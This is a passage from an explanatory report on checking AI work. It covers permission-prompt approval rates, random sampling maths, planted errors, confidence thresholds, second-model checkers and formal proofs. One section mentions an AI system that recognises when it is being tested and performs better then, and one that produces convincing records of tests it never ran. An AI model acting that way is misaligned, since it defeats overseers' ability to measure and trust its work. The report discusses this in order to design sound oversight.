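Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some claims in one proposed class action and let others proceed. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The judge found it plausible that leaving the decision to an algorithm broke that promise, without ruling on whether Cigna had done so. The question for the court is therefore partly whether the doctors who signed the denials made the decisions themselves, which matters even if most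 of the denials were correct.

### Permission prompts that users nearly always approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands or changes files. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests, and gave this as a reason to let software make more of the decisions.

A 93% approval rate doesn't show that users approve without reading. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful user might refuse 18 of the harmful ones (90%), plus 52 harmless ones because they wanted the agent to try something else. A user who refused 70 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only one or two of the harmful ones (about 7%).

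To tell these users apart, someone would have to independently judge a sample of the requests, including approved ones, and compare how often people approved harmful requests with how often they approved harmless ones. Response times would also help, because someone who spends no longer on a 200-line script than on a one-word command probably isn't reading the script. Records of how often users later undid something they had approved would be useful too.

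Anthropic's other figures suggest that experienced users change how they supervise rather than simply stop supervising. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% among very experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have stopped reading each request and started watching for signs that the work was going wrong. Chen and Stratton found that code reviewers asked for more changes after their firms adopted agents, which also suggests that people who work with AI all day don't necessarily stop checking it.

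### Whether a human signature makes a flawed system look safe

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that restricted decisions made solely by machines, required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assumed that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green reads the research as showing that people mostly can't do so reliably.

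If Green is right, the human check adds little protection but makes the system easier to defend. An agency can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, and the people who bought or built the system avoid it. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. He says the public should then be able to review that evidence and reject the system.

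Naming an approver can still do some good. Someone who may have to explain a decision has a reason to look at it, and anyone the decision harms knows whom to hold responsible. Economic theory offers some support for this. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models people who have to step in when an AI system can't cope. Users who know that their attention is limited make more effort when they bear a larger share of the liability. The effect depends on that self-knowledge, which some users in the model lack.

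The same model supports Green's worry about who escapes blame. In its worked example, a manufacturer can sell a basic system or a more autonomous one that is better for society overall. If users pay for all the harm, the manufacturer earns 11 from the basic system and 7 from the more autonomous one, so it sells the basic one. If the manufacturer pays, it loses 1 on the basic system and earns 1 on the more autonomous one. A drawback of making the manufacturer pay is that it can then earn more by raising the price and selling to fewer people.

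People who approve AI work may also be blamed for the AI's errors on top of their own. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault for harm involving AI, and about a third gave some of it to the AI system. After learning that the system couldn't legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the person using it or to the victim.

The reply to Green works best when the approver has the time to check, the authority to refuse, and something to lose by signing carelessly. A radiologist reading one flagged scan usually has all three. According to ProPublica, one Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Working full time on nothing else, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim, too little to review each one properly even under threat of being held responsible. That threat might have led the doctor to refuse to sign,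 or Cigna to hire more doctors, but only if they expected someone to look into how the denials were made.

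## Checking a random sample instead of everything

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims. An auditor could have examined a random sample of 300 denials in 25 hours. If 5% of the denials were wrong, the sample would include about 15 wrong ones, enough to show a serious problem. But the audit would have missed nearly 15,000 other patients who were wrongly refused payment.

A *spot check*, which covers a random sample of the output, can show how often an AI system is wrong and whether that has changed. It may also keep checkers and suppliers careful if they know someone will look at some of their work. But it misses most individual errors. Someone who checks 5% of the outputs and notices 80% of the errors in them catches only 4% of all errors. By Deming's all-or-none rule, a random sample is never the cheapest way to catch errors, so the reason to take one is to measure the error rate.

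### How many outputs to check

If a share p of outputs is wrong, the probability that a random sample of n outputs contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that an AI system is more than 99% accurate.

If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is the error rate p at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With 300 clean checks the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Lijo's 140 clean drafts gave a bound of 2.1%. One error in 300 checks raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

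A sample of 300 is almost as informative about a million outputs as about 10,000, so sampling saves the most work when there is a lot to check. But the sample has to grow as the AI improves. At five minutes per check, showing that an error rate is below 1% takes 25 hours, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 2,500 hours.

These bounds assume that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices each error with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so 300 clean checks by someone who notices half of all errors only put the error rate below 2%.

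Checking a random sample can pay for itself by showing whether a firm should check everything. In the example of price quotations, each check cost $5, and checking them all saved money if more than 1.3% were wrong. For 10,000 quotations, checking everything saves $142,000 if the error rate is 5% and loses $30,800 if it is 0.5%. A sample of 300 costs $1,500 and would almost always distinguish these two rates, because the checker would find about 12 errors at 5% and one at 0.5%. If the true rate is close to 1.3%, the sample probably won't show which choice is better, but then the choice makes little difference to costs.

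### Noticing that the error rate has changed

Suppose a firm's AI has a 1% error rate, and the firm checks 100 random outputs a week and investigates if it finds four or more errors. Chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the firm has a 74% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is 14% a week, so the firm will take about seven weeks on average to notice.

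Small weekly samples will therefore usually catch a breakdown but can easily miss a gradual decline. At 10,000 outputs a week, seven weeks at the doubled error rate produce about 700 extra errors.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories have long used *acceptance sampling* to decide whether to accept a delivery. An inspector draws a fixed-size sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has no more defects than the *acceptance number*. For example, a firm could divide extracted figures into batches of 2,000, check 125 from each, and accept a batch if no more than three of the 125 are wrong. The firm can make the test stricter by lowering the acceptance number to two.

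| Error rate in the batch | Chance of acceptance, up to three errors allowed | Chance of acceptance, up to two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 87% |
| 2% | 76% | 54% |
| 3% | 48% | 27% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% |

The international standard ISO 2859-1 has rules for switching between stricter and looser sampling plans. Inspection is tightened when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches are rejected, and the tightening ends after five consecutive batches are accepted. A long run of good batches allows smaller samples. Because the amount of checking depends on the supplier's recent record, the supplier has a reason to keep quality up.

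If the firm checks every figure in a rejected batch, it will check about 10% of all figures when the error rate is 1% and about 88% when it is 5%. But if the checker notices only 80% of errors, the chance of accepting a batch with a 5% error rate rises from 12% to 26%.

Acceptance sampling also needs batches that differ in quality. If the AI has the same error rate on everything, a rejected batch is one whose sample happened to contain more errors, and its unchecked items are no more likely to be wrong than those in an accepted batch. The method therefore suits work batched by supplier, document type or model version.

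### Re-screening one cervical smear in ten

Laboratories that screen cervical smears have decades of experience with sampling work that is mostly right. A screener examines each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, and most smears are normal. US laboratories must have a qualified person re-screen at least 10% of the cases that the first screener called negative. The sample must include randomly chosen cases and cases from women at higher risk, and the screeners should not know in advance which slides the laboratory will choose.

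Re-screening a tenth of the slides finds few errors. *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears* describes a laboratory that re-screened 3,097 of 31,914 slides and found seven errors in the original reports, or one for every 442 slides. At that rate, the laboratory would have made about 72 errors and left about 65 uncorrected. At six or seven minutes per slide, each error took about 48 hours of re-screening to find. The title still calls the scheme worthwhile, which it could be as a way to measure the error rate.

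The main alternative is *rapid re-screening*, in which someone looks at every negative slide for about a minute. Pooled results from 14 studies suggest that this finds 4.7 times as many missed abnormalities as fully re-screening a random 10% of the slides, and 7.9 times as many of the most serious precancerous changes. This implies that rapid re-screening finds about half of the abnormalities that fully re-screening every slide would find, and about four-fifths of the most serious ones. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England were using rapid re-screening by 1999. Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2011), in *Improvement in the routine screening of cervical smears*, call the 10% random review the least effective internal method for finding missed cases.

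In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (2008), Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues tried both methods on 3,067 smears that a Brazilian laboratory had called negative.

| | Rapid re-screening | Full re-screening of a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Smears re-screened | 3,067 | 370 |
| Diagnoses changed | 109 | 43 |
| Changed to an abnormal result | 77 | 22 |
| Changed to a high-grade abnormality | 5 | 4 |

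Most of the other changes were to "unsatisfactory", meaning that the smear wasn't good enough to judge. Rapid re-screening found more than three times as many abnormal smears as the random sample did. But if the sample was representative, the whole set contained about 180 abnormal smears, so rapid re-screening missed more than half of them. The sample gave the better estimate of the total, although it included only 22 abnormal smears, so the true number could easily be 110 or 280.

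Rapid re-screening also took longer in total. Reading each slide took one minute, but changing slides and recording results raised the time to between 1.5 and 4.25 minutes per slide, or at least 77 hours for all of them. Fully re-screening the 370 sampled slides would have taken about 40 hours. Checking the sample may have found about as many abnormal smears per hour of work, so rapid re-screening got much of its advantage in this study from the extra time spent.

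A sample is also supposed to measure how many cases a laboratory misses. The CDC, the US public health agency, says an accurate rate has to come from random re-screening. Published rates ranged from under 1% to 93%, partly because studies calculated them differently. Even with a random sample, the rate comes out too low if the re-screeners miss cases too. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) examined this problem.

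Suppose 1,000 women have abnormal smears and the first screeners find 800 of them. A random 10% of the smears they called negative will contain about 20 of the 200 missed cases. Smears that one screener misses tend to be difficult, so the re-screener is likely to miss them too. If the re-screener finds only four of the 20, the laboratory will estimate that it missed 40 in total and report that it finds 95% of abnormal smears. Most US laboratories report figures well above 95%, but large blinded studies have found that the true figure is around 80%.

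In one comparison, the false-negative fraction was 5.9% in slides from higher-risk women and 3% in randomly chosen slides. But a sample targeted this way doesn't show the error rate for all women.

### Prescriptions filled by machines

Pharmacists traditionally check every prescription before it leaves the pharmacy. Several US states now let automated checks replace some of that work, usually after a test of the machine and with spot checks afterwards.

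The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Automated Technology Final Check Pilot Program* (2016) aimed to free pharmacists for other patient care without cutting their numbers. To qualify, a machine had to complete at least 2,500 checks with 99.8% accuracy while a pharmacist audited every check. It had to qualify again after any software upgrade. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Automated technology product verification*, an emergency rule in 2019, kept the same test.

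Under a 99.8% accuracy standard, a machine can make at most five errors in 2,500 checks. A machine with an error rate of 0.1% will pass 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.4% will pass 7% of the time. A machine with an error rate of exactly 0.2% will fail nearly 40% of the time, so a manufacturer needs a machine that is more accurate than the standard requires to be confident of passing.

Other states require continuing checks. The New Mexico Administrative Code's *Automated Filling Systems* requires a pharmacist to test at least 2% of a day's machine-filled prescriptions. It covers only solid oral medicines, excluding the most tightly controlled drugs. Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *Robotic pharmacy systems* requires hospital pharmacists to check a random 5% of the drugs that technicians take from automated storage carousels each day. Oregon Administrative Rules require pharmacists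 to audit a random sample of the barcode labels for robotic systems at least quarterly. Louisiana Board of Pharmacy rules allowed hospitals to drop manual checks after an initial validation if a pharmacist reviewed quality at least every 90 days.

Over the same period, checking a fixed percentage of items gives a much more precise estimate of the error rate where volume is higher. At 5%, a pharmacy that prepares 10,000 items a day checks 500 and can put a bound of 1% on its error rate within a day. One that prepares 100 a day checks five and needs 60 days to reach the 300 checks required for that bound.

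Virginia can accept such a small sample partly because machines still check every item. A pharmacist confirms that each barcode belongs to the right drug, the technician normally scans every unit, and a nurse normally scans it again before the patient gets it. Pharmacists still have to check anything picked without scanning. Most AI-written text has no equivalent of a barcode, so a firm that samples 5% of it leaves the other 95% unchecked. The rules also show only what regulators were willing to accept, which is weaker evidence than a count of wrong drugs reaching patients.

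### Correcting a total with a sample

When people use AI to label a large collection of text, they often want a total rather than each label. They can then check a random sample of the labels and use the errors they find to correct the total, without finding most of the AI's mistakes.

Take a consultation with 50,000 responses, like the one the British government sorted with Consult. Suppose the AI finds that 12% of responses raise a certain theme. Reviewers read 500 random responses and find 20 where the AI missed the theme and five where it wrongly found it. The AI's count for the sample is 15 too low, which is 3% of 500, so the corrected estimate for the whole consultation is 12% plus 3%, or 15%.

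The margin of error on that estimate is about 1.9 percentage points. If the reviewers had ignored the AI's labels and used only their own 500, the margin would have been 3.1 points, and they would have had to read about 1,300 responses to bring it down to 1.9. At a minute each, 500 responses take a little over eight hours, well under the 22 hours that experts spent checking Consult's work on the water review.

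This works only if the reviewers choose responses at random and judge them without being swayed by the AI's label.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

Suppose a clerk approves 1,000 figures without looking, and ten are wrong. A supervisor who re-checks 50 of them at random has a 60% chance of finding no errors. If the supervisor plants 30 wrong figures among the 1,000, a clerk who doesn't look will miss all 30, while one who catches 80% of errors will miss about six.

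Airports do this routinely. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of real passengers' bags, and the software immediately shows the screener whether an image was planted. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to suggestions from 1964 or earlier for testing radar operators and industrial inspectors. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags.

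To see whether the scores reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found planted images more often than real items, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images probably catches less than 90% of real items.

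Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough ranking, as long as the images weren't too easy. Decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, required 214 on average. If a clerk checks 1,000 outputs a month and 3% of them are planted errors, the clerk would need more than three months to see 100 planted errors and about seven to see 214. Even after 100, a clerk who catches 80 could have a true detection probability from about 0.71 to 0.87.

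The evidence that planting errors makes people better at finding real ones is weaker. The airport's scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise the planted images. They may also assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that nothing was planted, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep doing covert tests.

Planted errors should resemble real ones. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* warns that artificial-looking images could undermine the practice of inserting fake threats into baggage scans. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. A firm could plant mistakes that its AI has actually made. In *Quality Assurance in Cervical Cytology Screening*, researchers used real cases, hiding 20 difficult abnormal smears among 1,000 negative ones. Rapid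 re-screening found nine of the 20, and the automated system PAPNET found 19.

Planting 300 errors among 10,000 outputs adds only 25 hours of checking to the more than 830 already needed. Someone also has to make the errors and remove any that the checker misses, or wrong figures will end up in the accounts.

### Paying for care that the firm rarely inspects

Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors and paying workers to correct them, which can be far cheaper than paying a bonus for correct results. Suppose a check costs the worker $5 and catches 80% of errors, and the firm plants errors in 3% of outputs and pays $208 for each one the worker corrects. The worker then earns about $5 per output by checking and nothing by skipping the check. The firm's cost stays near $5 per output, whereas a bonus for correct results would cost about $6,249 per output when the AI is 99.9% accurate. The firm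 must pay only for proper corrections, because otherwise the worker could collect the bonus by rejecting everything.

If an inspection can show whether someone worked carefully, inspecting less often and paying more each time looks even cheaper. Suppose careful work costs the worker $5 and an inspection costs the firm $20.

| Share of jobs inspected | Payment when an inspection finds careful work | Firm's average cost per job |
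|---|---|---|
| All | $5 | $25 |
| One in 10 | $50 | $7 |
| One in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5.02 |

The firm can always save a little more by inspecting less often, so there is no best contract. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues prove this for a general model and show that either of two restrictions restores a best contract. One bars the firm from committing to an inspection rate in advance, and the other bars it from paying more for inspected work than for the same work uninspected.

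Real workers would object long before the payment reached $5,000. Few people would work hard on 1,000 jobs for one chance at a large reward, especially if they suspected the firm might skip the inspection. A firm that relies on random inspection therefore has to inspect often enough for its staff to see it happen.

### When a clean sample misleads

A sample that shows a low error rate may miss the errors that matter most. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs $1 million, which is an average loss of $100 per output. A sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none of these mistakes. Even 3,000 checks that found none would not rule out a rate ten times as high. Where such errors are possible, the firm needs some other protection, such as requiring a person to approve payments above a set amount.

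A sample is also less informative when errors occur together. Suppose an extraction tool garbles every figure in one out of every 100 documents and makes no other mistakes. A checker who takes 300 figures from 300 different documents has a 95% chance of finding an error. A checker who takes 30 figures from each of ten documents does the same number of checks but has only a 10% chance. Checking many figures in one document may be quicker, but the second sample is only about as useful for estimating the error rate as ten figures from ten different documents.

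The error rate can change even when the AI doesn't. Suppose a tool gets 0.1% of printed invoices wrong and 10% of handwritten ones. If 5% of invoices are handwritten, the overall error rate is 0.6%. If a new supplier raises that share to 30%, the rate rises to 3.1%, and last month's sample no longer applies. A random sample of 300 taken before the change would have contained only about 15 handwritten invoices, so it is better to sample each kind separately. A new version of the model also needs a fresh sample, as Wisconsin requires a new test after a software upgrade.

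Sampling fails if the supplier or the system performs better when it knows its work is being checked. Garbuz and colleagues give the example of a client who buys AI-written code and can't see which model produced it. A vendor could use its best model during a trial and a cheaper one afterwards, and a one-off validation test would not reveal the switch. Random samples of everyday work would, provided the client chose them after delivery. Choosing afterwards also protects against an AI system that can recognise a test, because the outputs to be inspected have not yet been chosen when it does the work. It doesn't protect against errors the inspector can't see, such as a convincing record of tests that the system never ran. The value of d is close to zero for such errors, so a sample of any size will appear free of them.

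## Choosing what to check by confidence scores and automatic tests

Random sampling treats every output as equally likely to be wrong. If a firm can tell which outputs are doubtful, people can check only those. This *selective checking* is the exception to Deming's all-or-none rule. The "normal" tag in PRAIM would have been an example if radiologists had stopped reading the tagged scans.

A firm could check its price quotations selectively as follows:

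1. Give every quotation a score for how likely it is to be right.
2. Have people check some past quotations without seeing the scores, and record how many were wrong at each score.
3. Use those results to choose a threshold.
4. Send out new quotations that score above the threshold, and have people check the rest.
5. Spot check the ones that went out, because otherwise nobody would notice if the threshold stopped working.

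Suppose 10,000 quotations include 200 wrong ones, and step 2 shows that the errors are spread like this:

| Score | Quotations | Wrong | Error rate at this score | Error rate at this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 38 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Below 0.90 | 500 | 90 | 18% | 2% |

The last column shows the trade-off. The firm can accept 60% of quotations unchecked with 0.2% of them wrong, or 95% with 1.2% wrong.

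In the earlier example, checking a quotation cost $5 and paid for itself if more than 1.3% were wrong. The firm should therefore check every quotation that scores below 0.99. Checking these 4,000 quotations saves about $52,000, compared with $27,000 for checking all 10,000. A firm that only wanted fewer than 1% of its unchecked quotations to be wrong would also leave the second group unchecked, even though checking that group saves slightly more than it costs. The average error rate among its unchecked quotations would still be 0.6%.

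Selective checking may also help the checkers stay alert. Errors make up 4.7% of the quotations they see instead of 2%, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

### What makes a score useful

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right, so that 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. If an AI system is right 98% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.98, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide what to check.

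The score also has to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Scores that rank outputs well are useful even if they are all too high, because past cases show how often outputs with a score of 0.99 were correct.

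Language models tend to overstate their confidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that the ranges models gave with 99% confidence contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average.

### Ahuja's test on financial documents

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much a confidence score could reduce checking in financial work. The study used six tasks: extracting fixed fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising filings and comparing fees across funds. Models from four families did each task in three ways, and Ahuja ran each of the 72 resulting configurations three times.

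In the plain version, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document didn't support one. In the third, it then re-read its work against the source and made corrections.

In 57 of the 72 configurations, the model got everything right on at least one case, which might be all a firm sees in a demonstration. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for regular use, which required 99% accuracy, the same answer every time, genuine citations, and confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones.

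Ahuja then worked out how many answers, starting with the least confident, a person would have to check to leave no more than 1% wrong. To imitate real use, Ahuja set the threshold on half the cases and applied it to the other half.

| Version | Share to check | Share to check, with hindsight | Configurations that kept to the 1% limit | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 |
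| Citations and confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 |
| The same, plus self-checking | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 |

Self-checking nearly doubled the running time but reduced the checking only slightly. It made citations a little more reliable but didn't make the answers more accurate. Ahuja describes this version as the only one that failed to hold the error limit, but holding it 16 times out of 20 is hardly different from holding it 17 times, and even three failures in 20 would worry a regulated firm.

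Thresholds chosen with hindsight look better because the person choosing already knows where the errors are. If the wrong answers in a batch scored 0.72, 0.81 and 0.90, a threshold just above 0.90 catches them all, but a wrong answer in the next batch may score 0.96 and be missed. The person also knows which tools made almost no errors, and can leave their work unchecked even if they give no scores. This probably explains most of the gap for the plain version, where the realistic figure was 2.7 times the hindsight figure. With self-checking, the realistic figure was lower than the hindsight figure, presumably because some thresholds let too many errors through.

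People can still check a random sample when a tool states no confidence, so Ahuja is too pessimistic in arguing that such a tool gives them no basis for checking less than everything. All the models extracted the fixed fields perfectly, even in the plain version, and a firm could have learned this from a sample and stopped checking those fields. So the fall from 100% to 49% is probably due in large part to easy tasks. The confidence scores were weak, averaging 0.63 without self-checking and 0.65 with it on the scale from 0.5 to 1, and only 0.52 for summaries of real filings.

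Each task also needs its own thresholds. One model got 93% of answers right overall but only 32% in reconciliation, where it did little better than guess whether the balances matched.

These results come from one author and a small sample. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones but gave Ahuja known answers to check against. Even so, one answer key was wrong, and for a time two models' correct answers were marked as errors. The calculation also seems to assume that people catch every error they look at. The plain version got only 83% of reconciliation answers right, so a person who checked all of them and caught 80% of the errors would still leave 3.3% wrong. The study is a good reason to distrust thresholds tested with hindsight, but other firms shouldn't expect to check 49% of their AI's work.

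### How many past cases a threshold needs

Showing that a threshold is safe can take a lot of checking. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) had one model answer about 8,500 questions on financial reports and a second model score the answers. The first model could make up to ten attempts at each question, using the second's comments to revise its answer. Cho and Sun wanted to release answers without human review only if they could be 90% confident that no more than 5% of the released answers were wrong. They used the dataset's answers, with corrections, in place of experts' judgements.

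The best safe rule was to release an answer only if it got full marks from the second model. This released 25% of the answers, of which 1.2% were wrong. With 1,000 checked answers, the method approved this rule in only three of 30 trials and sent every question to a person in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29 of 30.

Cho and Sun needed so many checks partly because they were testing three thresholds at once, each with ten limits on the number of attempts. Most of the checked answers came from the looser thresholds and did not help judge the strictest one. If a firm had decided in advance to test only the full-marks rule, about 150 checks of answers with full marks would have been enough roughly nine times out of ten.

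The number of checks needed also depends on how far the true error rate is below the limit. In a simulation, 600 checks were usually enough when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, but it took 16,300 when the gap was one point. Cho and Sun prove that halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of checks needed, no matter how a firm chooses which answers to check. If a firm keeps the same error limit, it therefore needs fewer checks to approve a threshold for a more accurate AI.

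### When people improve on the AI's answer

Sending an output to a person helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with fact-checking. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and took its score from the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false" as the next word. To calibrate the scores, they sorted them into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

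In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each after seeing the AI's estimate. They could search the web and earned more for being accurate. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI.

But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied the AI's answer. So a second experiment, with new participants, tried letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and leaving the other 45% or so to people.

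| Who decided | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person read. Having people judge every statement with the AI's help took more than twice as long as selective checking. It also gave worse results, because people too often overruled the AI when it was confident and right. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases barely changed accuracy.

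Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. Their main mistake was to trust their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and showed no sign of overconfidence. Advice to trust the AI more might therefore help radiologists but do little for amateurs.

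Agarwal and colleagues also predicted the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time when it could search the web. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, whose help would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. The gain may be even smaller, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined from the newer model were statements with a wrong or ambiguous label.

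These participants were untrained and spent under a minute on each statement, so experts might add more. The study also weighted every mistake equally. In medicine or banking, a firm might let AI decide alone only where a mistake would do little harm.

### Detailed inspection after a cheap first signal

A firm that buys AI work may also want to stop the supplier from secretly using a cheaper model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the client first looks at a cheap signal and then uses it to decide whether to pay for a detailed inspection.

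In one example, the supplier can answer questions with any of three older OpenAI models. The client can cheaply check whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, or pay for a detailed inspection in which a person compares it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the client inspects only the short answers and pays $0.47 for each one the person prefers to the reference. It pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. If each preferred answer is worth $2 to the client, its average gain is $1.00 per answer after costs, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the result of the cheap check.

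Inspecting the short answers made sense because the cheapest model tended to write longer ones than the most expensive model, so a short answer was a sign that the supplier had used the better model. The inspection then gave the client a reason to pay well for it. A firm that wants to find errors should inspect the outputs most likely to be wrong, but it can make sense to inspect the ones that look best if the aim is to reward a supplier for using a good model. Inspecting short answers might not work for long in practice, because a supplier could tell the cheap model to be brief.

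Saig and colleagues also apply the idea to code. The client runs a few tests first and sometimes then runs a larger set. If the extra tests are cheap, the client should run them only when the code passes all the first ones. If they cost more, the client should run them only when the code fails all the first ones, and if they are too expensive, the client shouldn't run them at all.

### Tests and second models

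An automatic test can do a first check of every output without using anyone's time. For example, software can add up the lines of an invoice and compare the sum with the total the AI extracted. This will catch most misread digits but not a wrong supplier name. Tests of code have the same limit, since a program that passes them all can still fail on an input nobody thought to test.

Tests also make it less worthwhile for people to check the work that passes. If a test removes 70% of the errors made by a 99% accurate AI system, a person needs about 34 hours to find one error, up from about ten, assuming that each check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. People might do better to spend that time looking for the kinds of error the test can't catch.

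A second AI model can check work that a simple test can't, such as a summary or an argument. But like AI code reviewers, it may make the same mistakes as the first model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 20 of them because of a misunderstanding that both models share. If the second model catches 90% of the other 30, 23 errors remain, and running it again can't remove the 20 that come from the shared misunderstanding.

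Cho and Sun got similar results. They tried releasing an answer once the second model had given several high scores in a row to that answer and the ones before it.

| Lowest score required | Wrong after three high scores in a row | Wrong after five high scores in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 7.4% | 5.7% |

Two more rounds of approval by the second model removed less than a quarter of the remaining errors. They should have removed most of them if the model had made its mistakes independently each time. The second model was stronger than the first, but both came from OpenAI, so a checker from a different company might have done better.

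Having AI check AI answers can improve accuracy. In Cho and Sun's experiment, repeated comments from a second model helped raise accuracy from 54% on the first attempt to 89% on the tenth. But Liu, Li and colleagues argue that such checks can't establish whether an answer is correct, because a mistake learned in training can appear every time. The second model's approval also doesn't show how many errors are left, so a firm still needs people to check a sample.

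People can also give too much weight to their agreement with an AI system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this *correlation neglect*, where people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they know when both rest on the same evidence. If an analyst and an AI system rely on the same mistaken press release, their agreement adds no assurance. Checking against different evidence would be better, for example by comparing an invoice with the order and the delivery note instead of having a second model reread the invoice.

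### Machine-checked proofs

For some software and mathematics, AI can supply a proof that a computer can check. The proof states the claim and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step is valid, so people don't have to follow the argument. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI can try again.

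Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 200 working years to read them. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

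The libraries belong to a Google project that runs *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a particular type of processor running Linux.

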